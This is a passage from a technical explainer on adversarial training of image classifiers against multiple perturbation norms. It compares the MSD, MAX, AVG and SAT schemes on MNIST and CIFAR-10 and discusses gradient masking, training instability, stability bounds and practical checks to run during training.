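| 333 entries equal to $c$, the rest zero | $1.0c$ | $0.36c$ | $1.0c$ |
| One entry equal to $c$, the rest zero | $0.003c$ | $0.02c$ | $1.0c$ |

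The L1 column assumes the attack puts the whole step on one value. If the attack splits the step among 5 to 20 values, the rise in the last row is only $0.05c$ to $0.2c$, but L1 still gives the largest rise.

In general, L-infinity beats L1 when

$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_\infty}>\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_\infty}.$$

The left side is 1 if only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient and 3,072 if the gradient is equally large everywhere, so it roughly counts the pixel values with large gradients. The right side is 333 for the CIFAR-10 steps. Doubling the L-infinity step to 0.006 would halve it to 167, and the attack would choose L-infinity on more images.

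In a single-norm attack, step sizes mainly affect how quickly and precisely the search proceeds, but in MSD they also determine which norm the network trains on. Maini and colleagues adjusted them to counteract unwanted bias towards one perturbation type, and found that the same adjustment didn't help MAX or AVG. This is probably because the separate attacks in MAX and AVG have enough iterations to reach the edges of their balls with any of the step sizes tried, so their final losses change little.

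One natural choice is to make the step sizes proportional to the radii. For a loss that is linear in the pixel values, the norm that wins the first iteration would then be the one whose ball contains the highest loss. The tuned steps differ from this rule:

| Dataset | Steps needed to cross the radius (L-infinity, L2, L1) | $\alpha_1/\alpha_\infty$ | $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
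| CIFAR-10 | 10, 25, 12 | 333 | 400 |
| MNIST | 30, 20, 12.5 | 80 | 33 |

The steps slightly favour L-infinity over L1 on CIFAR-10, but they favour L1 quite strongly on MNIST. For a linear loss on MNIST, the L-infinity ball contains a higher loss than the L1 ball once the gradient is spread over more than 33 values, but the L-infinity step beats the L1 step only when it is spread over more than 80. This fits what Maini and colleagues found with MAX and AVG on MNIST, where they had to strengthen the L1 attack to get reasonable results.

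L2 is at a disadvantage. For any gradient, $\|g\|_2^2\le\|g\|_1\|g\|_\infty$, so the predicted L2 rise can be the highest only if

$$\alpha_2>\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_\infty}.$$

The same argument ruled out L2 attacks under MAX for a linear model, with radii in place of step sizes. On CIFAR-10 the right side is 0.055, well above the L2 step of 0.02, so to first order the L2 step never raises the loss the most, whatever the gradient. Splitting the L1 step among up to 20 values doesn't change this. On MNIST the right side is 0.089 and the L2 step is 0.1, so the L2 step can raise the loss the most, but only by a small margin. If the gradient has $k$ equal entries and is zero elsewhere, this happens for $k$ from 65 to 99.

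These calculations from the update rule leave out the projections and the curvature of the loss. The linear prediction is probably least reliable for L1, whose step moves a few pixel values by 0.05 to 0.2 each, while the L-infinity step moves every value by only 0.003. MSD doesn't rely on the prediction, because it measures the actual losses in line 4.

The measured choices nevertheless largely match the prediction. Croce and Hein trained a network on CIFAR-10 with their own version of MSD and counted how often it chose each norm's step across all images and iterations. It chose the L-infinity step most often, the L1 step a quarter to a third as often, and the L2 step almost never. Their step sizes were different, so the calculation above doesn't apply exactly.

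They found the same pattern in the final choices of MAX. Comparing the norms at every step therefore gave a fairly similar mix of perturbation types to comparing them once at the end. However, the counts are averages, so they don't show how often a single attack switches between norms.

### How projection can lock in a norm

When the attack switches norms, projection onto the new norm's ball can greatly shrink the perturbation. For example, an L-infinity perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 lies far outside the L2 and L1 balls, with an L2 norm of about 1.66 and an L1 norm of about 92. Projecting it onto the L2 ball shrinks each change to 0.009, and projecting it onto the L1 ball shrinks each change to about 0.004.

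An L1 candidate that starts from this perturbation therefore loses 87% of it to the projection before the comparison in line 4, and its one new step would have to make up for that loss. Switching from L1 to L-infinity is no easier. If twelve pixel values have moved from 0 to 1, the L-infinity projection cuts each to 0.03, which leaves 3% of the original change.

The problem starts early in the attack. If every pixel value has a nonzero gradient, one L-infinity step of 0.003 gives the perturbation an L1 norm of 9.2, and a second step raises it to 18.4, which is outside the L1 ball.

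A constructed example shows how this can make MSD weaker than MAX. Suppose the loss is linear, with gradient entries of 1 for 20 pixel values and about 0.11 for each of the other 3,052, which add up to 360. Suppose also that no pixel value reaches the limits of its range, and that the radii and steps are those for CIFAR-10. The loss can then rise by at most 0.03 × 360 = 10.8 in the L-infinity ball and 12 × 1 = 12 in the L1 ball. The table shows how far each candidate raises the loss above its starting value.

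| Iteration | L-infinity candidate | L2 candidate | L1 candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 1.00 | L-infinity |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.23 | 2.08 | L-infinity |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.31 | 2.29 | L-infinity |
| 11 | 10.80 | 3.26 | 2.29 | L-infinity |

In the first two iterations, the L1 candidate's loss is only 0.08 below that of the selected candidate. From the third iteration on, the L1 candidate has to be projected, and its loss stays at 2.29 no matter how many more iterations run. MSD ends at a loss of 10.8. MAX runs a separate L1 attack from the original image, reaches a loss of 12 after 12 steps, and trains on that perturbation.

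The projection blocks the switch here. If instead 360 pixel values had a gradient of 1 and the rest had a gradient of exactly zero, the L-infinity steps would leave the rest unchanged. The full perturbation would then have an L1 norm of 10.8, inside the L1 ball. MSD would choose the L1 step at the eleventh iteration and reach 12 one iteration later.

With a linear loss and these step sizes, MSD can wrongly start with L-infinity instead of L1 only if the gradient is spread over the equivalent of 333 to 400 values. The increase in loss is then at most about 17% smaller than with L1. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the norm that looks best at the start could be wrong more often.

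Switching norms can also help, because a step in a second norm may move the perturbation away from a local peak where a single-norm attack would have stopped. MSD may therefore find a higher loss than MAX on some images and a lower one on others. The algorithm does not guarantee better results overall, and the example shows that it can do worse even when the loss has no local peaks. Maini and colleagues describe MSD as converging directly on the trade-off that minimises the worst-case loss, but their support for this is experimental.

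The experiments below compare networks trained with each scheme, and the accuracies of these networks also depend on the rest of the training recipe. A direct test of the two searches would run both attacks on the same network and compare the losses they reach.

### The 2020 experiments

On MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained the small convolutional network from Mądry and colleagues for 15 epochs, with 100 MSD iterations per image. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized residual network, for 50 epochs with 50 iterations per image. They used the usual radii, with 0.03 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10.

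They tested each network on 1,000 images with four L-infinity attacks, eight L2 attacks and three L1 attacks, some of them gradient-free.

| Training | Union accuracy, MNIST | Union accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on one norm | 3.7% | 27.5% |
| AVG | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |

The abstract on the conference page for Maini and colleagues' paper gives 46.1% for MSD on CIFAR-10, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. The 47.0% figure comes from the proceedings version.

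MSD beat the better of the other two schemes by 16.3 points on MNIST and 6.4 points on CIFAR-10. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test images, so that choice is unlikely to explain either lead. However, the figures don't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs.

MAX outperformed AVG on MNIST but did worse on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that these two older schemes are inconsistent and can produce poor trade-offs between the norms. It could also mean that Maini and colleagues had not found good settings for the two schemes.

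### How fair were the baselines?

The MAX and AVG networks did not train on exactly the perturbations they were later tested against. Maini and colleagues list these settings:

| Setting | MAX | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 radius in training, CIFAR-10 (0.5 in testing) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| L1 radius in training, MNIST (10 in testing) | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Attack iterations, CIFAR-10 (L-infinity, L2, L1) | 40, 50, 50 | 40, 50, 50 | 50 shared |
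| Attack iterations, MNIST (L-infinity, L2, L1) | 50, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 50 | 100 shared |
| End of training, CIFAR-10 | epoch 45 | epoch 50 | epoch 50 |

The L1 radius for MAX on MNIST is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 12 for both MAX and AVG, but the main text mentions the larger radius only for AVG and says MAX needed more restarts of the L1 attack.

The smaller L2 radius gave the best MAX and AVG networks that Maini and colleagues could find, although it looks like a handicap. It probably explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10. Both networks had more than 60% accuracy under L2 attacks, so attacks in the other two norms caused most of the loss in union accuracy. If L2 is rarely the strongest attack under MAX, as Croce and Hein found, the L2 radius should hardly affect that scheme.

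MSD worked with the intended radii, while MAX and AVG needed special adjustments. This is a practical argument for MSD. The comparison is weaker evidence about how well MAX and AVG can perform, because a different adjustment might have worked better.

Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with the published accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's MAX and AVG networks. On MNIST the radii were the same, so they reused their MSD network. For CIFAR-10 they trained a new wide residual network, the type Tramèr and Boneh had used, with about four times as many parameters as their own ResNet-18. They trained and tested it only against L-infinity and L1 perturbations, at Tramèr and Boneh's easier radii.

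| Setting | AVG, Tramèr and Boneh | MAX, Tramèr and Boneh | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three norms | 49.9% | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 at easier radii | 59.4% | 61.1% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, MSD's lead over MAX is only 2.1 points, compared with 12.1 points over the MAX network that Maini and colleagues trained themselves. The smaller lead suggests that MAX can come much closer to MSD than the 12.1-point gap implies, but it doesn't prove that their own MAX network was poor, because the radii, the architecture and the number of norms all differ between the two comparisons.

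Even the 2.1 points are doubtful, because the two groups tested their networks differently. Maini and colleagues tried to match the attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's paper, and left out random restarts because they found no mention of them there. But Tramèr and Boneh used up to 40 restarts for their norm attacks, so their test was probably harder.

On MNIST, the same MSD network had a union accuracy of 65.2% in this comparison but only 58.4% in the main evaluation, a stronger test with ten restarts and more kinds of attack. A drop a third as large would remove MSD's lead on CIFAR-10. Its lead on MNIST looks more solid, because even 58.4% is six points above the best result of Tramèr and Boneh.

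### Training without L2

Maini and colleagues also trained with MSD on MNIST without the L2 step, using only L-infinity and L1. Accuracy under PGD fell by about 1 point for each of these two norms and by about 2 points for L2. They conclude that including L2 helped against all three perturbation types.

The differences are small, and one percentage point is ten of the 1,000 test images. The comparison uses only PGD, so it doesn't cover gradient-free attacks. Perhaps the more useful result is that the network kept nearly all of its L2 accuracy without training on any L2 steps.

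MNIST is also where leaving out L2 should do more harm. The calculation that led Croce and Hein to leave out L2 on CIFAR-10 gives an L2 radius of only about 1.7 on MNIST, less than the 2 used in testing. The tuned step sizes fit this pattern, since the L2 step can give the highest loss at an iteration on MNIST but, to first order, cannot on CIFAR-10.

### Independent checks

Maini and colleagues state in their slides that others have reproduced the results on both datasets, citing *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019). Stutz and colleagues studied a different defence, training networks to give low-confidence answers on attacked images so that a user can reject those images. They used the published MSD networks as one of their baselines.

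They attacked those networks thoroughly, with seven kinds of attack and up to 50 restarts. But they did not train MSD themselves, did not test MAX or AVG, and did not report a union accuracy. Their L2 and L1 radii were also larger than the ones MSD had trained on (2 and 24 on CIFAR-10, for example). Only the L-infinity results are close to comparable:

| L-infinity accuracy of the published MSD network | Original evaluation | Stutz and colleagues |
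|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.03 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 62.7% | 65.7% |

The figures in the last column are 100% minus the reported error. Stutz and colleagues discarded each network's least confident answers, using a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images the network classifies correctly. This should make the accuracies slightly higher than in an ordinary test. They also list the MNIST network's training radii as 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, but the proceedings paper gives 2 and 10, so they may have tested an earlier network. Their results support the L-infinity robustness of the published networks, but don't reproduce the training or the advantage over MAX and AVG.

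Croce and Hein ran the more informative check, both re-testing the published networks and training new ones. Under their stronger attacks, the union accuracy of the published CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. A small part of this drop may be due to their slightly larger L-infinity radius (8/255, or about 0.031, compared with the original 0.03).

They then trained a ResNet-18 with each scheme, using the same recipe and an L2 radius of 0.5. Over three runs, union accuracy was 43.9 ± 0.8% for MSD and 44.0 ± 0.7% for MAX, so MSD's 12-point lead had disappeared. Their MSD network also did better than the published one under the same attacks, so the new recipe improved MSD too, though apparently much less than it improved MAX.

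Most of MSD's original lead over MAX on CIFAR-10 therefore probably came from a weak MAX network, not from comparing the norms at every step. The comparison leaves out the original MAX network, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in MAX came from the recipe. The new networks were also trained with ten-step attacks, and the result might differ with 50-step attacks, which give MSD more chances to switch norms.

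On MNIST, Croce and Hein re-tested all three published networks with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack:

| Published MNIST network | Union accuracy in 2020 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% |

All three accuracies fell, but MSD lost the least, and its lead over the better of the other two grew from 16 to 28 points. This is good evidence that the published MSD network is robust on MNIST. The comparison still depends on the original MAX and AVG networks, since Croce and Hein did not retrain either scheme on MNIST.

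## How training goes wrong and how to notice

In adversarial training, the loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding adversarial examples. The training log looks the same in both cases. Weakened attacks cause many of the problems that arise when one network trains against several norms.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of an MNIST network trained only against L-infinity perturbations. Nearly all its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight each. Such a filter acts as a threshold when combined with the rectified linear unit that follows it. The output is zero until the pixel value exceeds about 0.3 (or about 0.7 in some filters), then rises linearly.

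A simplified version is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)=\max(x-0.3,\,0)$.

| Pixel value $x$ | Filter output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 | 1 |

An L-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero. It can lower a white pixel to no less than 0.7, where the filter outputs 0.4. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the filter removes most of the perturbation and is a genuine defence against L-infinity attacks.

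At the usual radii, L1 and L2 attacks can push pixels past the 0.3 threshold. An L1 attack can turn ten black pixels white or raise 33 just past the threshold, and an L2 attack can turn four white or raise 44 past it. But the filter's gradient is zero at every black pixel, so it doesn't show which pixels PGD should change. The filters with small weights still have gradients, but these give little information about what happens beyond the threshold. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images, it was flat and then jumped abruptly. A gradient-free attack had found adversarial examples in directions at right angles to the ones PGD followed.

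The symptom is much higher accuracy under gradient-based attacks than under attacks that use only the network's outputs. The L-infinity network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE, a gradient-based L1 attack, but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which starts from a noisy image that the network misclassifies and restores pixels to their original values while the network stays wrong. The gap was similar in L2, with 78.1% under the gradient-based PGD attack and 14.0% under the output-only Boundary Attack.

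Minimising the training loss more thoroughly wouldn't help, because masking lowers that loss. The L-infinity network scores 78.1% under L2 PGD, higher than the 74.7% of a network trained on L2. The L2 network could have lowered its training loss by learning thresholds, but it reached a minimum with a higher loss and remained robust under other L2 attacks. Including L-infinity in the training encourages the network to learn thresholds, which also reduce the loss under the L1 and L2 gradient attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds in both their MAX and AVG networks.

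To check for masking, run a gradient-free attack next to the usual one. Maini and colleagues measured these L1 accuracies for their MNIST networks:

| Training | L1 PGD | Pointwise Attack | All L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 74.6% | 89.1% | 70.0% |
| L2 only | 51.1% | 83.3% | 43.4% |
| L-infinity only | 61.8% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| AVG | 66.5% | 45.4% | 39.2% |
| MAX | 61.2% | 65.3% | 52.6% |
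| MSD | 70.4% | 70.7% | 65.0% |

A gradient-free attack is normally weaker than a gradient-based one, and this holds for the networks trained only on L1 or L2. For the L-infinity and AVG networks, the gradient-free attack is much stronger, a clear sign of gradient masking. For MAX and MSD, the two attacks are about equally strong, so these networks may also have some masking.

The attacks should be combined image by image, because they can succeed on different images. Tramèr and Boneh's AVG network had at least 62.4% accuracy under each of three L1 attacks, but it classified only 53.9% of the images correctly under all three. Their CIFAR-10 networks passed the same test. The MAX network had 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE, 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack and 62.5% under all the L1 attacks together. Thresholds probably suit MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, while photographs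 have many values in between.

Looking at the filters is quicker than running an attack and can suggest a cause of masking, but it is less reliable, so testing for masking still requires an attack. Maini and colleagues saw that networks with many threshold filters were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. But they caution that the number of these filters is not consistently related to robustness or masking, and that a network with more of them may do better.

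Tramèr and Boneh suggest either training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several norms. Certified defences prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's prediction. Both approaches take a lot of computation. Restarting the L1 attack from random points takes less, but it helps only if those points lie beyond the threshold. A point drawn uniformly from the L1 ball of radius 10 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.013 on average, far less than 0.3. Starting points made by turning a few random pixels white would get past the threshold. With MSD, changing the relative step sizes also reduced the number of threshold filters.

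### Drift towards one norm

Maini and colleagues stopped their MAX run on MNIST after four of the 15 planned epochs because the drift towards L-infinity also made the network vulnerable to gradient-free attacks.

Masking is a plausible explanation. As thresholds form, the gradient-based L1 attack finds lower losses, so MAX selects it for fewer images. Training then concentrates on L-infinity, which strengthens the thresholds and further weakens the L1 attack. AVG always includes the L1 attack, but the L1 perturbations it trains on have become nearly harmless.

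The early stop came at the end of epoch 4, when the learning rate was still rising and had reached about two thirds of its peak. The schedule raised the rate from 0 to 0.001 over the first six epochs and lowered it back to 0 over the last nine, so the published MAX network never went through the small updates that normally finish training. A schedule compressed into four epochs might have given a better network, but Maini and colleagues don't report trying one.

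For AVG, they raised the L1 radius in training from 10 to 12, which made the L1 attack stronger relative to the others. Accuracy was still much lower under L1 (39.2%) than under L-infinity (65.2%). They suspect that Tramèr and Boneh's smaller radii in the first epoch rebalanced the attacks in a similar way.

Logging a separate accuracy for each norm after every epoch makes drift easy to see. On MNIST, gradient masking can hide the drift unless the L1 evaluation includes a gradient-free attack. Saving the weights after each epoch lets you go back to the best one. The images used to choose that epoch shouldn't count towards the final result, because picking the highest of many noisy accuracies overstates the model's accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for early stopping.

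### Sensitivity to settings

Maini and colleagues describe MAX and AVG as unreliable to train and MSD as much easier to tune. Their evidence is a search on MNIST over the step sizes of the attacks:

- 0.75, 0.8, 1.0 or 2.0 for L1
- 0.1 or 0.2 for L2
- 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 for L-infinity

These make 24 combinations for each method. A network's score was the share of images it still classified correctly under PGD in all three norms and the Pointwise Attack. Only about 10% of the MAX runs scored above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs scored above 50%. If each method had 24 runs, that is two or three MAX runs and about ten MSD runs. AVG was even more sensitive than MAX to the choice of combination. Under the gradient attacks alone, nearly all the networks scored above 50%, so gradient masking explains most of the failures.

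Each method was tuned over the same hyperparameter grid, but the grid suited MSD better because step sizes influence which norm MSD trains on. Maini and colleagues found that MAX and AVG networks were "nearly invariant" to step sizes. The filters of two MAX networks trained with L-infinity steps of 0.01 and 0.03 looked almost identical. MAX and AVG did improve with early stopping, more restarts of the L1 attack or a larger L1 radius, but the grid included none of these changes.

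In the search, MAX usually failed on MNIST with a standard 15-epoch run, and changing the step sizes rarely helped. That isn't quite the same as being sensitive to settings. If a method hardly responds to step sizes, 24 runs with different step sizes are close to 24 repeats of one experiment. A fairer search would give each method the same number of runs and vary the settings that matter for that method.

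The range of step sizes was also narrow. The best MAX, AVG and MSD networks all used an L-infinity step of 0.01, the smallest in the grid, so a smaller step might have worked better. For a new dataset, extending the range makes sense whenever the best value is at its edge.

Results can also vary between runs with the same settings. Xiao and colleagues ran each scheme five times on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of the union accuracy was 1.9 points for SAT but at most 0.6 for AVG, MAX and MSD. With a spread like SAT's, a two-point improvement in a single run is weak evidence of a real gain.

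### A network that resists only its own L1 attack

Maini and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on L1 alone. It did very well under the attack it had trained on, and almost nowhere else:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 73.3% |
| Its own L1 attack | 69.1% |
| Random black and white pixels | 35.5% |
| Pointwise Attack | 8.4% |
| All L1 attacks together | 7.9% |

The first two rows already look suspicious. The L1 attack, with a radius of 12, lowered the network's accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 28 for the MSD network. Random Gaussian noise within the L2 ball lowered accuracy more than the L1 attack did, to 62.3%. Accuracy was 29.8% under one version of L-infinity PGD and 0.6% under a second, another sign that the gradients were misleading.

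The network also handled ordinary image damage poorly. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the dataset with noise, blur and compression, it scored 57.8%, while a network without adversarial training scored 66.0%. All the other adversarially trained networks scored between 70.8% and 82.7%.

Xiao and colleagues used the same L1 attack and saw the same failure. Their L1 network had 93.2% accuracy on unaltered images, 89.8% under L1 attacks and 0% under L2 and L-infinity attacks. Its training loss fluctuated strongly in the middle of training and was low at the end. They explain that the attack, which changes only a few pixel values per step, rarely succeeded in the middle of training and eventually found no adversarial examples.

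An L2 attack can reveal that an L1 attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $12/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.217$ also has an L1 norm of at most 12. The true accuracy under L1 at radius 12 therefore can't be higher than the true accuracy under L2 at radius 0.217. If an L2 attack at that radius leaves fewer images correctly classified than the L1 attack does, the L1 attack is missing adversarial examples. If it leaves more, the L1 attack may still be weak, since both attacks could be missing adversarial examples.

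Training with a stronger attack, such as L1-APGD, fixes this. Training on other norms may also help. Maini and colleagues trained their AVG, MAX and MSD networks on CIFAR-10 with essentially the same weaker L1 attack, and adding the other L1 attacks to the evaluation lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Perhaps the shortcut that defeats the L1 attack fails against L2 and L-infinity attacks, so a network that has to resist all three can't rely on it. Joint training had the opposite effect on MNIST, where L-infinity encouraged the masking.

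### How smoothness affects stability

The accuracy of networks trained on several norms also fluctuates between epochs, often rising on one norm while falling on another. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this in 2022 through the smoothness of the loss, which they measure by the constant β.

Write $L_p(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on an image under norm $p$. It is smooth with constant $\beta_p$ if

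$$\|\nabla L_p(\theta_1)-\nabla L_p(\theta_2)\|\le\beta_p\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

for all weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Under their assumptions,

$$\beta_p=c_\theta+\frac{c_{\theta x}\,c_{x\theta}}{\mu_p}.$$

Here $c_\theta$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights when the image is fixed, and $c_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast it changes with the image. $c_{x\theta}$ bounds how fast the pixel gradient changes with the weights, and $\mu_p$ measures how sharply the loss peaks at the worst perturbation. When the weights change, the peak moves, and a flat peak can move so far that the next update trains on quite a different image.

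A neural network's loss usually has many peaks, so Xiao and colleagues also give a version that doesn't assume a single one. In that case the gradient can change by up to

$$c_\theta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\,c_{\theta x,p}\,\epsilon_p ,$$

where $c_{\theta x,p}$ is the version of $c_{\theta x}$ for norm $p$. The last term remains even if the weights hardly move, because the worst perturbation may jump from one side of the ball to the other. As with β, AVG has the mean of the three terms and MAX the largest. With terms of 1, 2 and 6, the limit on the jump would be 3 for AVG and 6 for MAX. These are upper limits, so they make larger jumps possible under MAX without proving that they occur.

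#### The stability bound

Smoothness affects generalisation through uniform stability. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training image changes the expected loss on any image by at most ε. The expected gap between the loss on new images and the loss on the training images is then also at most ε.

We can find ε for AVG by comparing two training runs on sets of $n$ images that differ in one image. Each update uses one randomly drawn image and step size α, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is at most $G$.

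1. With probability $1-1/n$, both runs draw the same image. If the loss is convex in the weights and $\alpha\le1/\beta$, the update can't move the two sets of weights further apart.
2. With probability $1/n$, they draw the image that differs. Each run moves by at most $\alpha G$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha G$.
3. After $T$ updates, the expected distance is at most $2\alpha GT/n$. Multiplying by the slope $G$ gives the bound on the loss.

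The generalisation gap is therefore at most $2G^2T\alpha/n$. The optimisation gap, which is how far the training loss remains above its minimum, is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2T\alpha}+\frac{G^2\alpha}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. Longer training reduces the optimisation gap but raises the bound on the generalisation gap in proportion to $T$. This agrees with the overfitting seen in practice, but the proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights.

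#### What the adaptive weighting gains and costs

The bound with a single step size requires $\alpha\le1/\beta_{\mathrm{AVG}}$. Suppose the constants $\beta_p$ for the three norms are 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30, so AVG can use a step of at most 0.033. If each norm has its own step $\alpha_p=1/\beta_p$, the steps are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.017, with a mean of 0.056. This mean is two thirds larger than the single step, which is the theoretical case for the adaptive weighting.

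A larger step isn't always better. For fixed $T$, the sum of the two bounds is smallest at

$$\alpha=\frac{D\sqrt n}{G\sqrt{T(n+4T)}}$$

(the paper prints $2T$ instead of $4T$), so the larger steps help only if smoothness would otherwise keep α below this value. Unequal steps also favour some norms over others, which adds a bias term to the optimisation gap. From the proof, this term is

$$B\cdot\frac13\sum_p\frac{|\alpha_p-\bar\alpha|}{\bar\alpha},$$

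where $\bar\alpha$ is the mean step and $B$ is the most that any of the losses can exceed its value at the optimum. In the example it is $0.53B$. A gap of $B$ is the worst possible result, so the guarantee is very weak, and more training doesn't shrink this term. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the bias and rely on experiments to show that the weighting helps.

In practice, the method sets each step in inverse proportion to the loss, which can give a weak attack too much influence. Suppose the losses are 0.05 for L1, 0.8 for L2 and 1.45 for L-infinity. The step multipliers are then 15.3, 0.96 and 0.53. For images with exactly these losses, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score has a magnitude of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.77. Multiplying each derivative by its step multiplier shows that L1 would contribute about 44% of the update, compared with 4% under AVG, even though the L1 attack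 hardly changes the network's answers. The paper's tests used the same L1 attack as training, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem.

Averaging the weights over time is a simpler remedy for the fluctuations. From epoch 60 of 100, Xiao and colleagues kept a running average,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta ,$$

and used it as the final network. Accuracy became much steadier from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points for AVG, 1.8 for MSD, 2.7 for MAX and 3.4 for SAT. SAT has the noisiest updates, so it makes sense that it gained the most. The average takes one extra copy of the weights and almost no computation, which makes it worth using with any of the four schemes.

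### Staying too long on one attack

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme form of instability by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network, already trained against L-infinity attacks, on one attack after another for three epochs each. Summed over all the stages and all the attacks tested, the losses in robust accuracy exceeded the gains by 35.5 percentage points. Training on a pixelation attack even lowered accuracy under that attack.

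They blame the distance that the weights travel while training on a single attack. Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over two attacks, $\Delta\theta$ the change in the weights while training on the second one, and ψ the angle between the gradient of $R$ and the gradient of the second attack's loss. To second order, $R$ doesn't increase as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda},$$

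where λ is the largest curvature of $R$ and ψ is less than 90 degrees. With a gradient of length 1, a curvature of 10 and an angle of 60 degrees, the limit is 0.1. At 80 degrees it falls to 0.035. If training on the first attack has converged, that attack's gradient is close to zero and the angle is small, so the main danger is moving too far rather than starting in the wrong direction.

Switching attacks after every batch keeps these movements short. If each batch moves the weights by 0.02 in the same direction and the limit is 0.1, five batches in a row with the same norm would reach the limit. With three norms and 391 batches, SAT produces about three such runs per epoch. A fixed rotation produces none, but it wasn't more accurate than SAT in their experiments, so occasional repeats probably do little harm.

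Accuracy early in fine-tuning is a poor predictor of final accuracy. On SVHN, every method's accuracy was unstable until about epoch 6 and changed little after epoch 10. Wang, Wei and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, which may have contributed to the instability.

Training for too long can also make a network less accurate. One network in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* lost most of its L1 accuracy after its best checkpoint, even though training switched frequently between the norms. Detecting such a loss requires comparing checkpoints on held-out images until the end of the run.

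### Checks during a run

- **After every epoch, measure per-norm and union accuracy on at least 1,000 held-out images.** With 20 attack steps per norm, this takes 60,000 gradient computations, or 4% of a MAX epoch on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks. The standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 points. On a single batch of 128 images, which Xiao and colleagues used for their additional experiments, it is 4.4 points.
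- **Every few epochs, run a gradient-free attack in L1 and L2.** Stop and investigate if it leaves fewer images correct than PGD does.
- **Compare L1 accuracy with accuracy on unaltered images.** If they are within a few points of each other at the usual radius, suspect the attack before trusting the network.
- **Under MAX and MSD, log how often each norm is chosen.** A norm whose share falls towards zero may have a weak attack. L2 on CIFAR-10 is an exception, since it is rarely the strongest there anyway.
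- **Check that union accuracy is no higher than the lowest per-norm accuracy.** Xiao and colleagues list an L-infinity network with 17.2% accuracy under L1 and a union accuracy of 40.1%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.
- **Save the weights after every epoch, along with their running average.** Repeat the final configuration with several random seeds before comparing it with another scheme.

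## Which objective gives the best union accuracy, and which norm each favours

In the most controlled comparison of the four schemes, Croce and Hein took one ResNet-18 that already resisted L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with each scheme for three epochs. They used five random seeds, tested at the usual radii (8/255, 0.5 and 12) and timed each scheme on the same type of graphics card.

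| Scheme | Union accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.7% | 83.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 41.0 ± 0.3% | 83.5% | 161 |
| AVG | 40.6 ± 0.4% | 84.2% | 479 |
| MAX | 42.2 ± 0.6% | 82.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6 ± 0.2% | 82.2% | 306 |

Training on several norms matters far more for union accuracy than which of the four objectives is used. Every scheme raised union accuracy by at least 32 points, and the best and worst differ by only 2 points.

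The standard deviations in the table are for single runs. A mean over five runs varies less, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations.

| Gap | Size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| MSD over MAX | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| SAT over AVG | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| MAX over SAT | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| MSD over SAT | 1.6 | 0.16 |
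| MAX over AVG | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| MSD over AVG | 2.0 | 0.20 |

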